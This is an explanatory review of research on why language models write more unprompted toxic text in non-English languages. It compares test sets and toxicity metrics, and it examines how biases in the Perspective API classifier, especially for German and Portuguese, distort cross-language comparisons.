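# Why unprompted toxicity is higher in the non-English output of language models

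## What is unprompted toxicity, and which causes have been proposed?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Unprompted toxicity is toxic text, such as insults, slurs or obscenities, that a model sometimes writes in ordinary use, when nobody has asked for it or tried to provoke it. Researchers who compare languages have found that this happens more often in some other languages than in English. Researchers have proposed four causes for the difference. It may also arise because the software that scores the texts for toxicity treats languages unequally.

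### What counts as toxic

Most studies define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition comes from Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives a text a score from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats the score as the probability that a text is toxic and sets the threshold at 0.5. Later multilingual studies kept that threshold.

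In practice, an output counts as toxic if it is scored as toxic, because nobody can read millions of outputs. Gehman and colleagues checked the score against human judgment on a small English sample. Three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their judgments correlated with the score at 0.83 for the documents but only at 0.65 for GPT-2's texts.

### Three senses of "unprompted"

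"Unprompted" can refer to three rather different experiments. In the purest one, the model gets no prompt. Gehman and colleagues gave five models only the marker that opens a text and drew 10,000 short passages from each. They estimated that the most toxic passage in a batch of 100 would have an expected toxicity score above 0.5 for every model, and 0.65 for GPT-2.

The continuation test, which also comes from *RealToxicityPrompts*, is much more common. The team took 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each as a prompt. About 77,000 of these prompts scored below 0.5, which the team counted as non-toxic. Each model then wrote 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The team chose this design because most deployed systems of the time completed text that a user had half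 written, according to *Real Toxicity Prompts*, the Allen Institute for AI's web page about the project.

The share of non-toxic openings that led to at least one toxic continuation ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 across the five models. GPT-2's figure was higher after these openings (0.48) than when it started from nothing (0.33), and highest after toxic openings (0.88). One model, set to write in the style of Wikipedia, was much less toxic than the others when it started from nothing, but close to them when it continued sentences from the web. Some of the openings most likely to lead to toxic text looked innocent but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

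In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) extended this test to other languages by machine-translating 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and called the resulting toxicity "accidental". In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) instead collected mostly original web text in 17 languages, but deliberately drew half of their documents from the toxic half of the scale. Many of their prompts are therefore not harmless, so their results mix unprompted and provoked toxicity.

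Most people would have the last sense in mind, where someone asks a chatbot an ordinary question and gets abuse back. There is also little research on it. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists five test sets for toxic generation, and only one draws on real conversations with models. That set is in English, and its makers picked prompts that get past safeguards. Jain and colleagues tried a translated sample of real user messages to ChatGPT, which drew less toxicity from models than their web text did. They also balanced that sample across the toxicity scale, so it contains many rude messages.

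### Why compliance with harmful requests is a separate matter

A model shows unprompted toxicity when, for example, it answers a request for a cake recipe with a slur. This is a different fault from politely explaining how to build a bomb, which is dangerous but not rude to anyone. The two are easy to confuse because both come under "safety" and both seem to get worse in smaller languages.

Training Aya, an open model that follows instructions in 101 languages, to refuse harmful requests made it much less likely to answer them but barely changed its unprompted toxicity. Human annotators found that the original version gave harmful answers to 89–90% of harmful requests in English, Arabic and Hindi. After Üstün and colleagues trained a version on examples of refusals, the rate fell to 4–11%. When given harmless openings, both versions produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts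 for 8% of prompts, averaged over 14 languages. The most toxic continuation scored slightly higher on average in the refusal-trained version (0.24 against 0.22). Adding a written safety instruction before open-ended prompts about racial and gender groups raised the probability of toxic output by around 19%.

Unlike unprompted toxicity, compliance with harmful requests can be lower in languages other than English. With GPT-4 as the judge, the original Aya gave harmful answers to only 65% of harmful requests in Zulu. Üstün and colleagues attributed such low rates to the model's weaker writing in those languages. A model needs a better command of a language to write usable instructions than to produce a slur.

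Dan and colleagues treat safety failure and eliciting toxicity as two views of one problem. That is reasonable for toxicity that an attacker draws out, which they are discussing at that point, but the Aya result is a good reason not to extend it to harmless prompts. The same caution applies to *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which set out to provoke failures in Singapore's languages and found the highest rates of hateful tweets in Singlish, Malay and Tamil. Adding two worked examples of the task to the prompt raised toxicity substantially in most models, so these rates depend heavily on how strongly the prompt encourages toxicity.

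### How developers make a model

Each proposed cause acts at a particular step in the making of a model, so the steps matter.

Developers download web text in bulk, sort it by language, and then run pretraining filters over it. A filter can be a blocklist, which removes every page that contains a listed word, or a classifier, which removes pages it scores as toxic or of poor quality.

Next, pretraining adjusts the model to predict each next token in the remaining text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it gets in the manner of the text it learned from. Gehman and colleagues showed how much that text matters by giving GPT-2 further pretraining. The chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted generations fell from 0.33 to 0.09 after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 0.93 after training on toxic ones.

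Instruction tuning trains the base model to answer requests, using requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Refusal data, examples in which the model declines a harmful request, can be added at either step. Üstün and colleagues mixed theirs into instruction tuning, at 3% of the total.

English dominates the data used to tune language models. Üstün and colleagues report that 73% of popular instruction datasets are primarily English, and Dan and colleagues describe preference data as concentrated in a small set of well-resourced languages.

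### Three ways to measure it

Suppose a model writes *K* continuations for each prompt *p* in a set *P*, and the classifier gives continuation *i* of prompt *p* the score *s*. Average toxicity is the mean of all the scores:

$$\text{AT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_{p,i}$$

Expected maximum toxicity keeps only the worst continuation of each prompt and averages those:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\max_{i}\, s_{p,i}$$

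Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches 0.5. The bracket below counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\max_{i}\, s_{p,i} \geq 0.5\right]$$

These can disagree about which of two languages is worse. Here is an invented case with two prompts and three continuations each.

| | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | AT | EMT | TP |
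|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Language B | 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.525 | 0.5 |

The model's outputs in language A are all slightly rude, but none reaches the toxicity threshold. In language B, all are civil except one, which scores 0.90. Language A is worse by average toxicity, while B is worse by expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability. If B's one toxic output scored 0.60 instead, its expected maximum would drop to 0.375, below A's, and B would be worse only by toxicity probability.

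This happens with real models too. For GPT-3.5, Jain and colleagues report the highest average toxicity in their "low-resource" group (0.216, against 0.207 for the middle group), but the middle group has the higher expected maximum (0.335 against 0.330) and the higher toxicity probability (0.287 against 0.271). The differences are small, but a claim about which languages fare worst can depend on them.

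Üstün and colleagues point out that expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise with the number of samples, *K*, because more samples give more chances of a toxic one. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation would be about 18% in 10 samples and 40% in 25. Jain and colleagues used 10 samples and Üstün and colleagues used 25, so their figures on these measures are not directly comparable. Average toxicity does not have this problem, although it can hide rare toxic continuations.

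### The proposed causes and what each predicts

- Pretraining filters cover few languages well, so more toxic pages survive in the others. If so, base models should already show the gap, and the toxic share of web text should be similar across languages before filtering and unequal after it.
- Preference and refusal data are scarce outside English, so tuning teaches restraint mostly in English. A cause that lies only here predicts no gap in base models. The gap should appear with tuning and close when developers add such data in the language concerned.
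- Web text in smaller languages is noisier and more toxic to begin with. In that case the languages should differ in the raw text, before any filter has touched it, and a model trained on equally clean text in each language should show no gap.
- Models have a weaker command of smaller languages, and weak command makes their output drift into toxic text. The gap should then follow measured skill in each language, even where the training text is equally clean, and shrink as skill improves.

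The fifth possibility is that the classifier gives higher scores to some languages for equally rude text. If so, human writing should show the same gap, and fluent speakers who rate the model's output should not find it. Üstün and colleagues raise this concern about their own high scores for German. A small bias can greatly change the measured toxicity when scores are near the threshold. If the classifier added 0.10 to every score for language A in the invented case, the language's toxicity probability would rise from 0 to 1 without any change in the texts.

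The causes can also act together, so the tests separate them less cleanly than the list suggests. A gap in base models would show that preference data cannot be the only cause, but tuning might still widen the gap, so it is useful to compare its size before and after tuning. Filters and noisy web text would both produce a gap in base models, and telling them apart requires examining the text before filtering.

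Researchers usually offer only a correlation between toxicity and resource level, meaning how much text and labelled data exist for a language. Jain and colleagues suspected that models did badly in Hindi because most pretraining collections contain little Hindi and because developers had done no safety tuning in it. As support, they pointed out that average toxicity falls as resources increase. But languages with fewer resources plausibly have worse filters, less preference data, noisier text and weaker models all at once, so any of these four causes could explain the trend.

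Studies define resource levels differently. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted languages into six classes by counting labelled datasets in two large catalogues and, for unlabelled text, Wikipedia pages. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, which have about a billion speakers in total and almost no data. Jain and colleagues relabelled classes 3, 4 and 5 as low, medium and high because Perspective API supported only 17 languages when they ran their tests, all of them in class 3 or above. Their "low-resource" group consists of Indonesian alone, which Üstün and colleagues count as mid-resourced. Perspective API gave no scores for the roughly 2,400 languages in classes 0 to 2, which include Zulu and Lao.

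## How large is the gap, and where does it appear?

In PolygloToxicityPrompts, the main multilingual test of toxic continuations, the gap between better- and worse-resourced languages is small. Jain and colleagues tested seven models in all 17 of its languages and found that average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 to 0.05 higher in the "low-resource" group than in the "high-resource" one. The low-resource group contains only Indonesian, so it is weak evidence for a general trend. Many of the prompts were also toxic themselves.

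### How the test works

To build the test, Jain and colleagues used Perspective API to score the toxicity of more than 100 million web documents. The documents came from two collections of training text: mC4, which covers about 100 languages, and The Pile, which supplied more English. For each language, the team aimed for 6,250 documents from each quarter of the toxicity scale and used the first half of each document as a prompt. This gave 25,000 prompts per language and 425,000 in total. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, while those in the older English test were half-sentences.

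In nine languages, including Indonesian and Czech, less than 0.01% of a sample of 5 million pages was toxic, so the team added about 70,000 toxic texts machine-translated into these languages. On average, translations make up nearly a third of the prompts in the nine languages, and translation can itself change how toxic a text is.

Much of the toxic material is pornography. When Jain and colleagues ran the English prompts through Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, it put about 32% of them in its sexual content category and less than 2% in all the other unsafe categories together. Both of the Indonesian examples they print describe pornographic videos. A model that continues such a page in the same style gets a high toxicity score, but this is different from insulting a user who asked for help with a letter. The topics could also differ between languages, because the team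 balanced the prompts by toxicity score and not by subject.

The tests covered 62 models. Each model generated ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts per language, so a model tested in all 17 languages produced 850,000 texts. The team switched off the safety settings of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, and tested the other models without the filters that companies often add to chatbots. Users of the finished products may have seen less toxicity than these scores suggest.

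### Does toxicity rise as resources fall?

Jain and colleagues conclude that it does, based on results from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Aya 101 and five sizes of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model that follows instructions. The high group contains seven languages (English, Spanish, German, French, Japanese, Chinese and Arabic), and the medium group contains nine.

| Model | Average toxicity: high | Medium | Indonesian | Toxicity probability: high | Medium | Indonesian |
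|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 560M | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.272 | 0.239 | 0.311 |
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.345 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.230 | 0.349 | 0.279 | 0.433 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.331 | 0.268 | 0.416 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 0.342 | 0.289 | 0.416 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 0.340 | 0.350 | 0.394 |
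| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 0.264 | 0.287 | 0.271 |

Indonesian has the highest average toxicity in all seven models, which is the best evidence for the claim. But average toxicity rises steadily from the high group to the medium group to Indonesian in only three models. In the other four, all BLOOMZ models, it is lowest in the medium group. Toxicity probability rises steadily only in Aya 101. Jain and colleagues discuss only average toxicity because, they say, all their measures show similar trends, but here the choice of measure changes the result.

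The differences are also modest. GPT-3.5 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 27.1% of the Indonesian prompts and 26.4% of those in the high group. The largest such difference, in BLOOMZ 3B, is 8.5 percentage points. In average toxicity, the gap between Indonesian and the high group is roughly 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations, depending on the model. Jain and colleagues call differences below 0.15 standard deviations small when they compare models of different sizes. Average toxicity varied far more between models than between language groups. It ranged from 0.078 for one version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to 0.328 for Pythia, an English base model.

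With 5,000 prompts in Indonesian, gaps of this size are unlikely to be sampling noise. But Indonesian is the only language in the low-resource group, so anything peculiar to it or its prompts would look like an effect of low resources. The translated prompts are one possible alternative explanation. Another is that BLOOMZ's shortest and weakest completions may have scored low in some languages because they contained little text.

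We also can't infer anything from the trend about languages such as Zulu or Lao, which Perspective API could not score. A fair test of the claim would need several languages at each level, including the lowest.

### Which languages score highest and lowest

GPT-3.5, Aya 101 and BLOOMZ all produced highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, while Russian and Dutch had the lowest average toxicity. The study classes all four languages as medium-resource, so resource level, as the study measures it, does not explain the difference between Hindi and Russian.

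The levels are coarse, and Russian has far more web text than Hindi. A finer measure, such as each language's share of a model's training text, might still reveal a relationship. Jain and colleagues suggest something like this for Hindi, but they did not test it across the 17 languages.

Models built for one language complicate the ranking further. OpenHathi, a base model adapted to Hindi, had an average toxicity of 0.33 on the Hindi prompts, the same as the largest Pythia model on the English prompts. Airavata, a Hindi model tuned to follow instructions, scored only 0.19, lower than GPT-3.5's average for the whole medium group. Russian scored low in the multilingual models, but ruGPT-3.5, a Russian base model, scored 0.25 and wrote at least one toxic continuation for 45% of the prompts. These models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison of languages, but they show that a high score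 in Hindi or a low one in Russian depends on the model.

The gap between English and other languages is hard to find in these results. Jain and colleagues give scores for single languages only in a chart. Their tables group English with six other languages, so the study mostly compares one group of non-English languages with another, although it is easy to read as showing that other languages are worse than English. Jain and colleagues also remark that English scores were high, probably because long prompts got around the models' safeguards.

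For some of the models tested in fewer languages, Italian can be compared with English, German, Spanish and French as a group. The Llama 2 and Mistral base models were less toxic in Italian than in the group, but their tuned versions were slightly more toxic in Italian. The direction of the gap can therefore depend on whether the model has been tuned.

### How much toxicity comes from the prompt

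Models tend to continue a prompt in the same tone. Across all models, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its continuation. The correlation was 0.65 in base models, 0.49 in preference-tuned models and 0.44 in models with instruction tuning only. A linear relationship with the prompt's score therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in continuation scores in base models and 24% in preference-tuned ones (the squares of the correlations).

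In preference-tuned models, the toxicity of the output tracked that of the prompt mainly when the prompt was mild, with a correlation of 0.43 for prompts with low toxicity but only 0.16 for highly toxic ones. For models with instruction tuning only, the figures were 0.32 and 0.18. Tuned models seem to resist very toxic prompts fairly well, while staying polite after polite prompts and becoming slightly ruder after slightly rude ones.

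The correlation also varies between languages, which affects how to read the ranking. It was highest in English (0.60), Czech (0.60) and Hindi (0.59), and lowest in Russian (0.36), Chinese (0.36) and Swedish (0.38). Czech and Hindi are the two languages with the most toxic continuations, and Russian is one of the two with the least. Because half of the documents were toxic, a model that copies the tone of its prompts more closely in Hindi than in Russian will have a higher average toxicity in Hindi. This could happen even if the model were equally safe in both languages after harmless prompts.

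Jain and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may match the prompt well in English because they are good at following it, and in Czech and Hindi because weaker tuning leaves them behaving more like base models. This is possible, but an explanation in which both strong and weak skills lead to a high correlation would be hard to disprove. The English figure may also have a simpler explanation, since many of the base models in the study were tested only in English.

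Continuations covered the whole toxicity scale whatever the prompt's score, so harmless prompts sometimes led to toxic text. Jain and colleagues do not report how often this happened in each language. Every prompt has a score, so this would be simple to calculate, and it would be more direct evidence about unprompted toxicity than anything in their tables.

### What happens after harmless prompts

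The evaluation of the Aya model provides the best evidence on the gap in unprompted toxicity, because the model's developers removed any prompts that scored as toxic. They made the prompts by machine-translating whole English sentences and cutting each translation in half. In 14 languages, they compared the original Aya model and its refusal-trained version with mT0x, a less extensively tuned model built from the same pretrained model.

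All three models were substantially more likely to write something toxic in German and Portuguese than in the other twelve languages. Neither language is short of data, since German is in the top resource class and Portuguese is in the next one down. If scarce resources were the main driver of unprompted toxicity, we would not expect these two languages to have the highest rates.

The classifier may be partly responsible, as Aya's developers suspected for German. Perspective API scores most languages with one shared multilingual model, but Jain and colleagues note that it also uses separate single-language models for two of them, German and Portuguese.

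The two tests agree in one respect. Jain and colleagues, like the Aya team, found low scores for Russian and Dutch. But both used Perspective API, and a classifier that was too lenient in Russian would have produced the same agreement.

Harmless prompts also lead to much less toxicity. Aya's average rate after such prompts was 8%, with 25 attempts per prompt. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, its rate was 34% to 39%, depending on the language group, even with only ten attempts per prompt. The tests differ in other ways too, including prompt length, but toxic prompts surely explain a large part of the difference. A gap of a few percentage points between languages on the harder test could therefore be much smaller in ordinary use, or larger relative to the overall toxicity rate.

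A second experiment with Aya used neutral sentence openings about gender, ethnic and religious groups, such as "All Black women are". The developers translated 28 of these by hand into six languages (Chinese, Portuguese, French, Dutch, German and Swedish). They sampled 800 continuations per prompt, which makes at least one toxic result very likely. Judged by the most toxic continuation of each prompt, both versions of Aya were less toxic than mT0x in every language except English. In English, Aya was more toxic than mT0x about Asian people, white men and Indian men. Extra training therefore does not always help English most, though a comparison between models does not establish that English was the most toxic language.

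### Prompts that people translated

RTP-LX, a test set from 2024, avoids some of the problems of machine translation. It contains about 1,000 prompts from the English *RealToxicityPrompts*, which people translated into 28 languages and adapted to each culture. For some languages, they also wrote 50 to 100 toxic prompts with local references that a translation from English would miss.

This makes the prompts more comparable in meaning across languages. RTP-LX covers 28 languages, but Perspective API did not cover at least 11 of them when Jain and colleagues ran their tests, so researchers who want to use all 28 need another way to score the outputs. Many of the prompts in RTP-LX are also toxic, so the problem of provocation remains.

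Jain and colleagues tested multilingual models on RTP-LX and on their own set of web-text prompts. The models produced less toxic output on RTP-LX, which the researchers attributed to its shorter prompts. If they are right, absolute toxicity levels depend a good deal on prompt length, and figures from the two sets should not be compared directly.

### Results on newer models

The models in these studies are old, and few newer results give separate figures for each language. An exception is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which applied both RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts to versions of Llama 8B, a small open model from Meta. It reports attack success rates, the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful output. These prompts are closer to provocation than to ordinary use.

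| Llama 8B version and test | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, RTP-LX | 2.31% | 3.92% | 3.51% |
| Instruction-tuned, PolygloToxicityPrompts | 4.75% | 5.77% | 8.43% |
| Ablated, RTP-LX | 8.03% | 20.18% | 21.57% |
| Ablated, PolygloToxicityPrompts | 20.38% | 19.04% | 18.12% |

In a direct comparison across languages, the ordinary instruction-tuned model did best in English on both tests, as expected. The gap is not large in absolute terms. With about 1,000 prompts per language, the difference between English and German on RTP-LX would be about 16 outputs. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, the model did clearly worse in Italian than in German. It also had high toxicity rates in low-resource languages.

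The researchers had presumably removed the ablated version's tendency to refuse. Whether this version showed a gap depended on the prompts. English was by far the safest of the three languages on RTP-LX, but slightly the worst on PolygloToxicityPrompts.

Further safety training lowered the rates and changed the pattern across languages. After training on English data only, the average rate on RTP-LX was 1.56% in high-resource languages and 0.99% in low-resource ones. For a version trained on a balanced mix of languages, the rates were 2.30% and 2.16%. Low-resource languages therefore don't always have higher toxicity rates, even on prompts meant to provoke toxic output. However, these rates amount to only one or two outputs in a hundred, so small differences between the groups are weak evidence.

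The results for Apertus 1.5, an open multilingual model from Switzerland released in October 2026, are more recent but less detailed. Its developers ran a small version of PolygloToxicityPrompts in seven languages and published a single score per model. They tested English with a random sample from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Model | PolygloToxicityPrompts, seven languages | *RealToxicityPrompts*, English |
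|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 1.1% |

The multilingual scores are 6 to 24 times the English ones, but this does not show an enormous language gap, because the two columns come from different prompts, and those in the multilingual test are much longer. The English outputs were also judged by a version of Llama Guard, which looks for unsafe content and can miss plain rudeness. Jain and colleagues give an example from an early version, in which a passage full of swearing scored 0.93 on Perspective API but only 0.008 on Llama Guard.

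Comparing the two generations of Apertus is more informative, because both were evaluated on the same tests. The multilingual toxicity score rose from 4.7% to 7.9% in the smaller model and from 3.7% to 7.0% in the larger one. Both models improved on ToxiGen, an English benchmark about hateful statements, which the developers used to guide their safety tuning. The smaller model went from 70.4% to 81.8% and the larger from 62.5% to 86.8%. Better results on an English safety benchmark evidently do not guarantee less toxic output in other languages. Toxicity scores also rose in English, so this is not evidence that the language gap widened.

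None of these recent figures covers a leading closed model. The version of GPT-3.5 that Jain and colleagues tested dates from March 2023.

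## How much of the gap comes from the measuring tool?

Perspective API makes different errors in different languages, and the best-measured error is several times larger than the toxicity gap between GPT-3.5's high- and low-resource language groups. In German and Portuguese, the classifier's errors probably account for much of the apparent excess toxicity. For most other languages, there is too little evidence to estimate their share. The errors can also hide a real gap between the groups, because German is one of the best-resourced languages and its inflated scores raise the high-resource average.

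### How Perspective API scores a text

Jigsaw trained Perspective API on millions of comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The comments came from sites such as Wikipedia and The New York Times. The API covers the 17 languages of PolygloToxicityPrompts and also Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, according to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*.

Most of these languages share a model that reads text as characters rather than words. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A New Generation of Perspective API* and tested it on deliberate misspellings and hateful uses of emoji. German and Portuguese have separate models. Jain and colleagues report that these are convolutional networks, an older type, which Jigsaw trained to imitate larger multilingual models. Scores of 0.5 in German and Dutch therefore come from different models and may not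 mean the same thing.

The score is hard to interpret even within one language. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set of texts, half of which were toxic. Toxic text is much rarer in ordinary writing, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a text has an even chance of being toxic.

They also report that the classifier scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. GPT-3.5's continuations in PolygloToxicityPrompts averaged 524 characters, so the classifier may not have scored the ends of many of them. The limit may also affect languages unequally, since 501 characters hold far more content in Chinese than in English.

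### The bias in German

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, scored the toxicity of about 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.026 for the Italian ones. To check whether German speakers were ruder about vaccines, the team machine-translated the tweets into English and scored them again. The German median fell to 0.012. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the typical German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation, while the Italian scores barely changed.

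The team also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and reports similar results but gives no figures. This check is useful because a translator that softens insults could explain why German tweets score lower in English, but not why Italian tweets score higher in German than in English.

With a shift this large, a website that removed every tweet above a fixed score would remove about four times more of the German tweets than of their English translations (the median across different cut-offs). At a cut-off of 0.7, it would remove ten times more.

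The bias also appears in other kinds of text. In a random sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, the median toxicity score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English, although encyclopedia articles are unlikely to contain insults.

A handful of exact values also made up more than a tenth of the German scores, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. Nogara and colleagues looked for a cause in umlauts and particular words but found none. Wikipedia summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese showed no such spikes. The team suspected a fault in the multilingual model but could not inspect it. If a separate network scores German, as Jain and colleagues describe, the fault may well be in that network, and most other languages would be unaffected.

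Portugal was not among the 11 countries, but evidence from elsewhere suggests that Portuguese is the other language to worry about. Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues (2024) tested how well Perspective API separates hate speech from other messages, using AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful message above a random harmless one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The API reached 0.942 in English but only 0.744 in Portuguese. This shows that it sorts Portuguese messages badly, but not that it scores them all too high. A study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, cited by Nogara and colleagues, is more suggestive, because it used the same classifier and found German and Portuguese messages more toxic than English ones.

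German and Portuguese text gets high toxicity scores whether people or Aya wrote it, as we would expect if the classifier were inflating the scores.

### How the bias compares with the gap

GPT-3.5's average toxicity was about 0.02 higher in Indonesian than in the high-resource group. The median difference in score between a German tweet and its translation was 0.085, more than four times as much. A median difference isn't directly comparable to a difference between averages, but an error of this kind could be much larger than the gap.

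In this case the bias would make the gap look smaller. German is one of the seven languages in the high-resource group, so an extra 0.085 in German raises the group's average by about 0.012. Without that increase, the gap between the group and Indonesian would be 0.031 instead of 0.019.

An equal bias in Portuguese, one of nine languages in the middle group, would raise that group's average by about 0.009. GPT-3.5's middle group averages 0.010 higher than its high group, so this bias would account for nearly all of the difference. But correcting both German and Portuguese would leave a difference of 0.013, close to the original, because the two errors largely cancel.

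These sums only illustrate the scale of the problem, because tweets are short and informal, and the classifier may misjudge a model's paragraphs by a different amount. The bias may be larger for more toxic text. Nogara and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between a German tweet's score and the drop in that score after translation into English. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, since most English scores were close to zero and so the drop nearly equaled the German score. But if the bias does grow with the score, it would be worse in PolygloToxicityPrompts, where toxic prompts push the scores up.

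The classifier affects that test in a second way, because Jain and colleagues also used it to sort the prompts by toxicity before scoring the continuations. If it overstates toxicity in German, a German prompt with a score of 0.8 is milder than an English one with the same score. Milder prompts should make the model's German continuations less toxic, but the classifier would also score those continuations too high. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

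### What happens when the same text changes language

Before testing any model, Aya's developers translated their harmless English prompts and ran the classifier on them. It marked roughly 5% more of the prompts as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other ten languages.

Bias in the classifier is one possible reason for the gap, and the developers suggest word order as another. Each prompt is the first half of a translated sentence. Korean puts the object before the verb, so rude words from the end of an English sentence can move into the half that becomes the prompt.

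Removing the prompts that scored as toxic made the test fairer, but the same classifier still scored the continuations, and the sets of prompts no longer matched because some languages had lost more prompts than others. However, the models' continuations scored especially high only in German and Portuguese, so the inflated scores for Hindi and Korean prompts did not carry over to the continuations to the same extent.

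In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 prompts in 18 languages, scored the replies for toxicity, then translated the replies into English and scored them again. One set contained the ten prompts that had produced the most toxic replies in a collection of 52,002, and another contained 20 requests for insults. Because these prompts were chosen to elicit toxicity, the results are useful for assessing the classifier but provide little evidence about ordinary use.

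| Language of reply | Ten toxic prompts: original reply | In English | Twenty insult prompts: original reply | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.421 | 0.251 | 0.406 | 0.387 |
| German | 0.456 | 0.357 | 0.602 | 0.395 |
| Portuguese | 0.420 | 0.382 | 0.526 | 0.382 |
| Hindi | 0.224 | 0.214 | 0.279 | 0.211 |
| Czech | 0.212 | 0.146 | 0.445 | 0.422 |
| Russian | 0.231 | 0.323 | 0.349 | 0.382 |
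| Dutch | 0.238 | 0.274 | 0.392 | 0.435 |
| Indonesian | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.349 | 0.412 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that translation into English generally lowered the scores, but most of the fall comes from German and Portuguese. For the insult prompts, the average over the 17 languages other than English fell from 0.371 to 0.349. Without German and Portuguese, it hardly changed (0.345 before translation and 0.344 after). Scores rose in 8 of the 17 languages. German and Portuguese insults scored much higher than English ones in the original language and about the same in translation.

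The other rows are relevant to the ranking in PolygloToxicityPrompts, where models scored highest in Hindi and Czech and lowest in Russian and Dutch. In both of Zhang and colleagues' tests, translation lowered the scores for Hindi and Czech and raised them for Russian and Dutch. The classifier may therefore give the first pair scores that are too high and the second pair scores that are too low, which would exaggerate the differences between them. This is only a hint, because the tests used just 10 and 20 prompts, and there is some evidence against it for Hindi. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored only 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

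### Why translation is an imperfect check

The first row of the table shows the weakness of this method, which is that rewording alone can lower the score. Zhang and colleagues also "translated" the English replies into English, which amounted to paraphrasing them, and the average score for the ten toxic prompts fell from 0.421 to 0.251. The German score fell less in the same test. In the insult test the English score hardly fell, so the German result there is much more convincing.

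Translation systems can soften a swear word or leave out slang they cannot translate. They can also add an insult that the original did not contain. Some words are offensive in one culture and harmless in another, so even a perfect translation may be more or less rude than the original. The English score also comes from the classifier, so if the classifier scores English too low, every other language will look too toxic by comparison.

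The Italian tweets help rule out some of this for German, because a translator that softened everything should have lowered the Italian scores too. The translator may still have handled rude Italian better than rude German.

Fluent speakers of each language could check the classifier more directly by rating the same outputs. Jain and colleagues agree that human ratings would help, but say they would be difficult to collect at the scale of their experiments, partly because people disagree about what is toxic. Rating a few hundred outputs per language would be enough to detect an error as large as the German one.

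### Machine-translated prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts

Translation also affects the prompts. The machine-translated texts that Jain and colleagues added in nine languages were all meant to be toxic. If they all ended up in the toxic half of the scale, they make up about 60% of the toxic prompts in those languages.

The translations are unevenly spread across resource levels, which complicates comparisons. They appear in two of the seven high-resource languages (French and Arabic), six of the nine medium-resource languages (Czech, Dutch, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish), and Indonesian, the only low-resource language. A difference between the groups could therefore partly reflect how models respond to translated text, which may read oddly or cover subjects that are unusual on websites in the target language. We don't know whether this makes the continuations more or less toxic.

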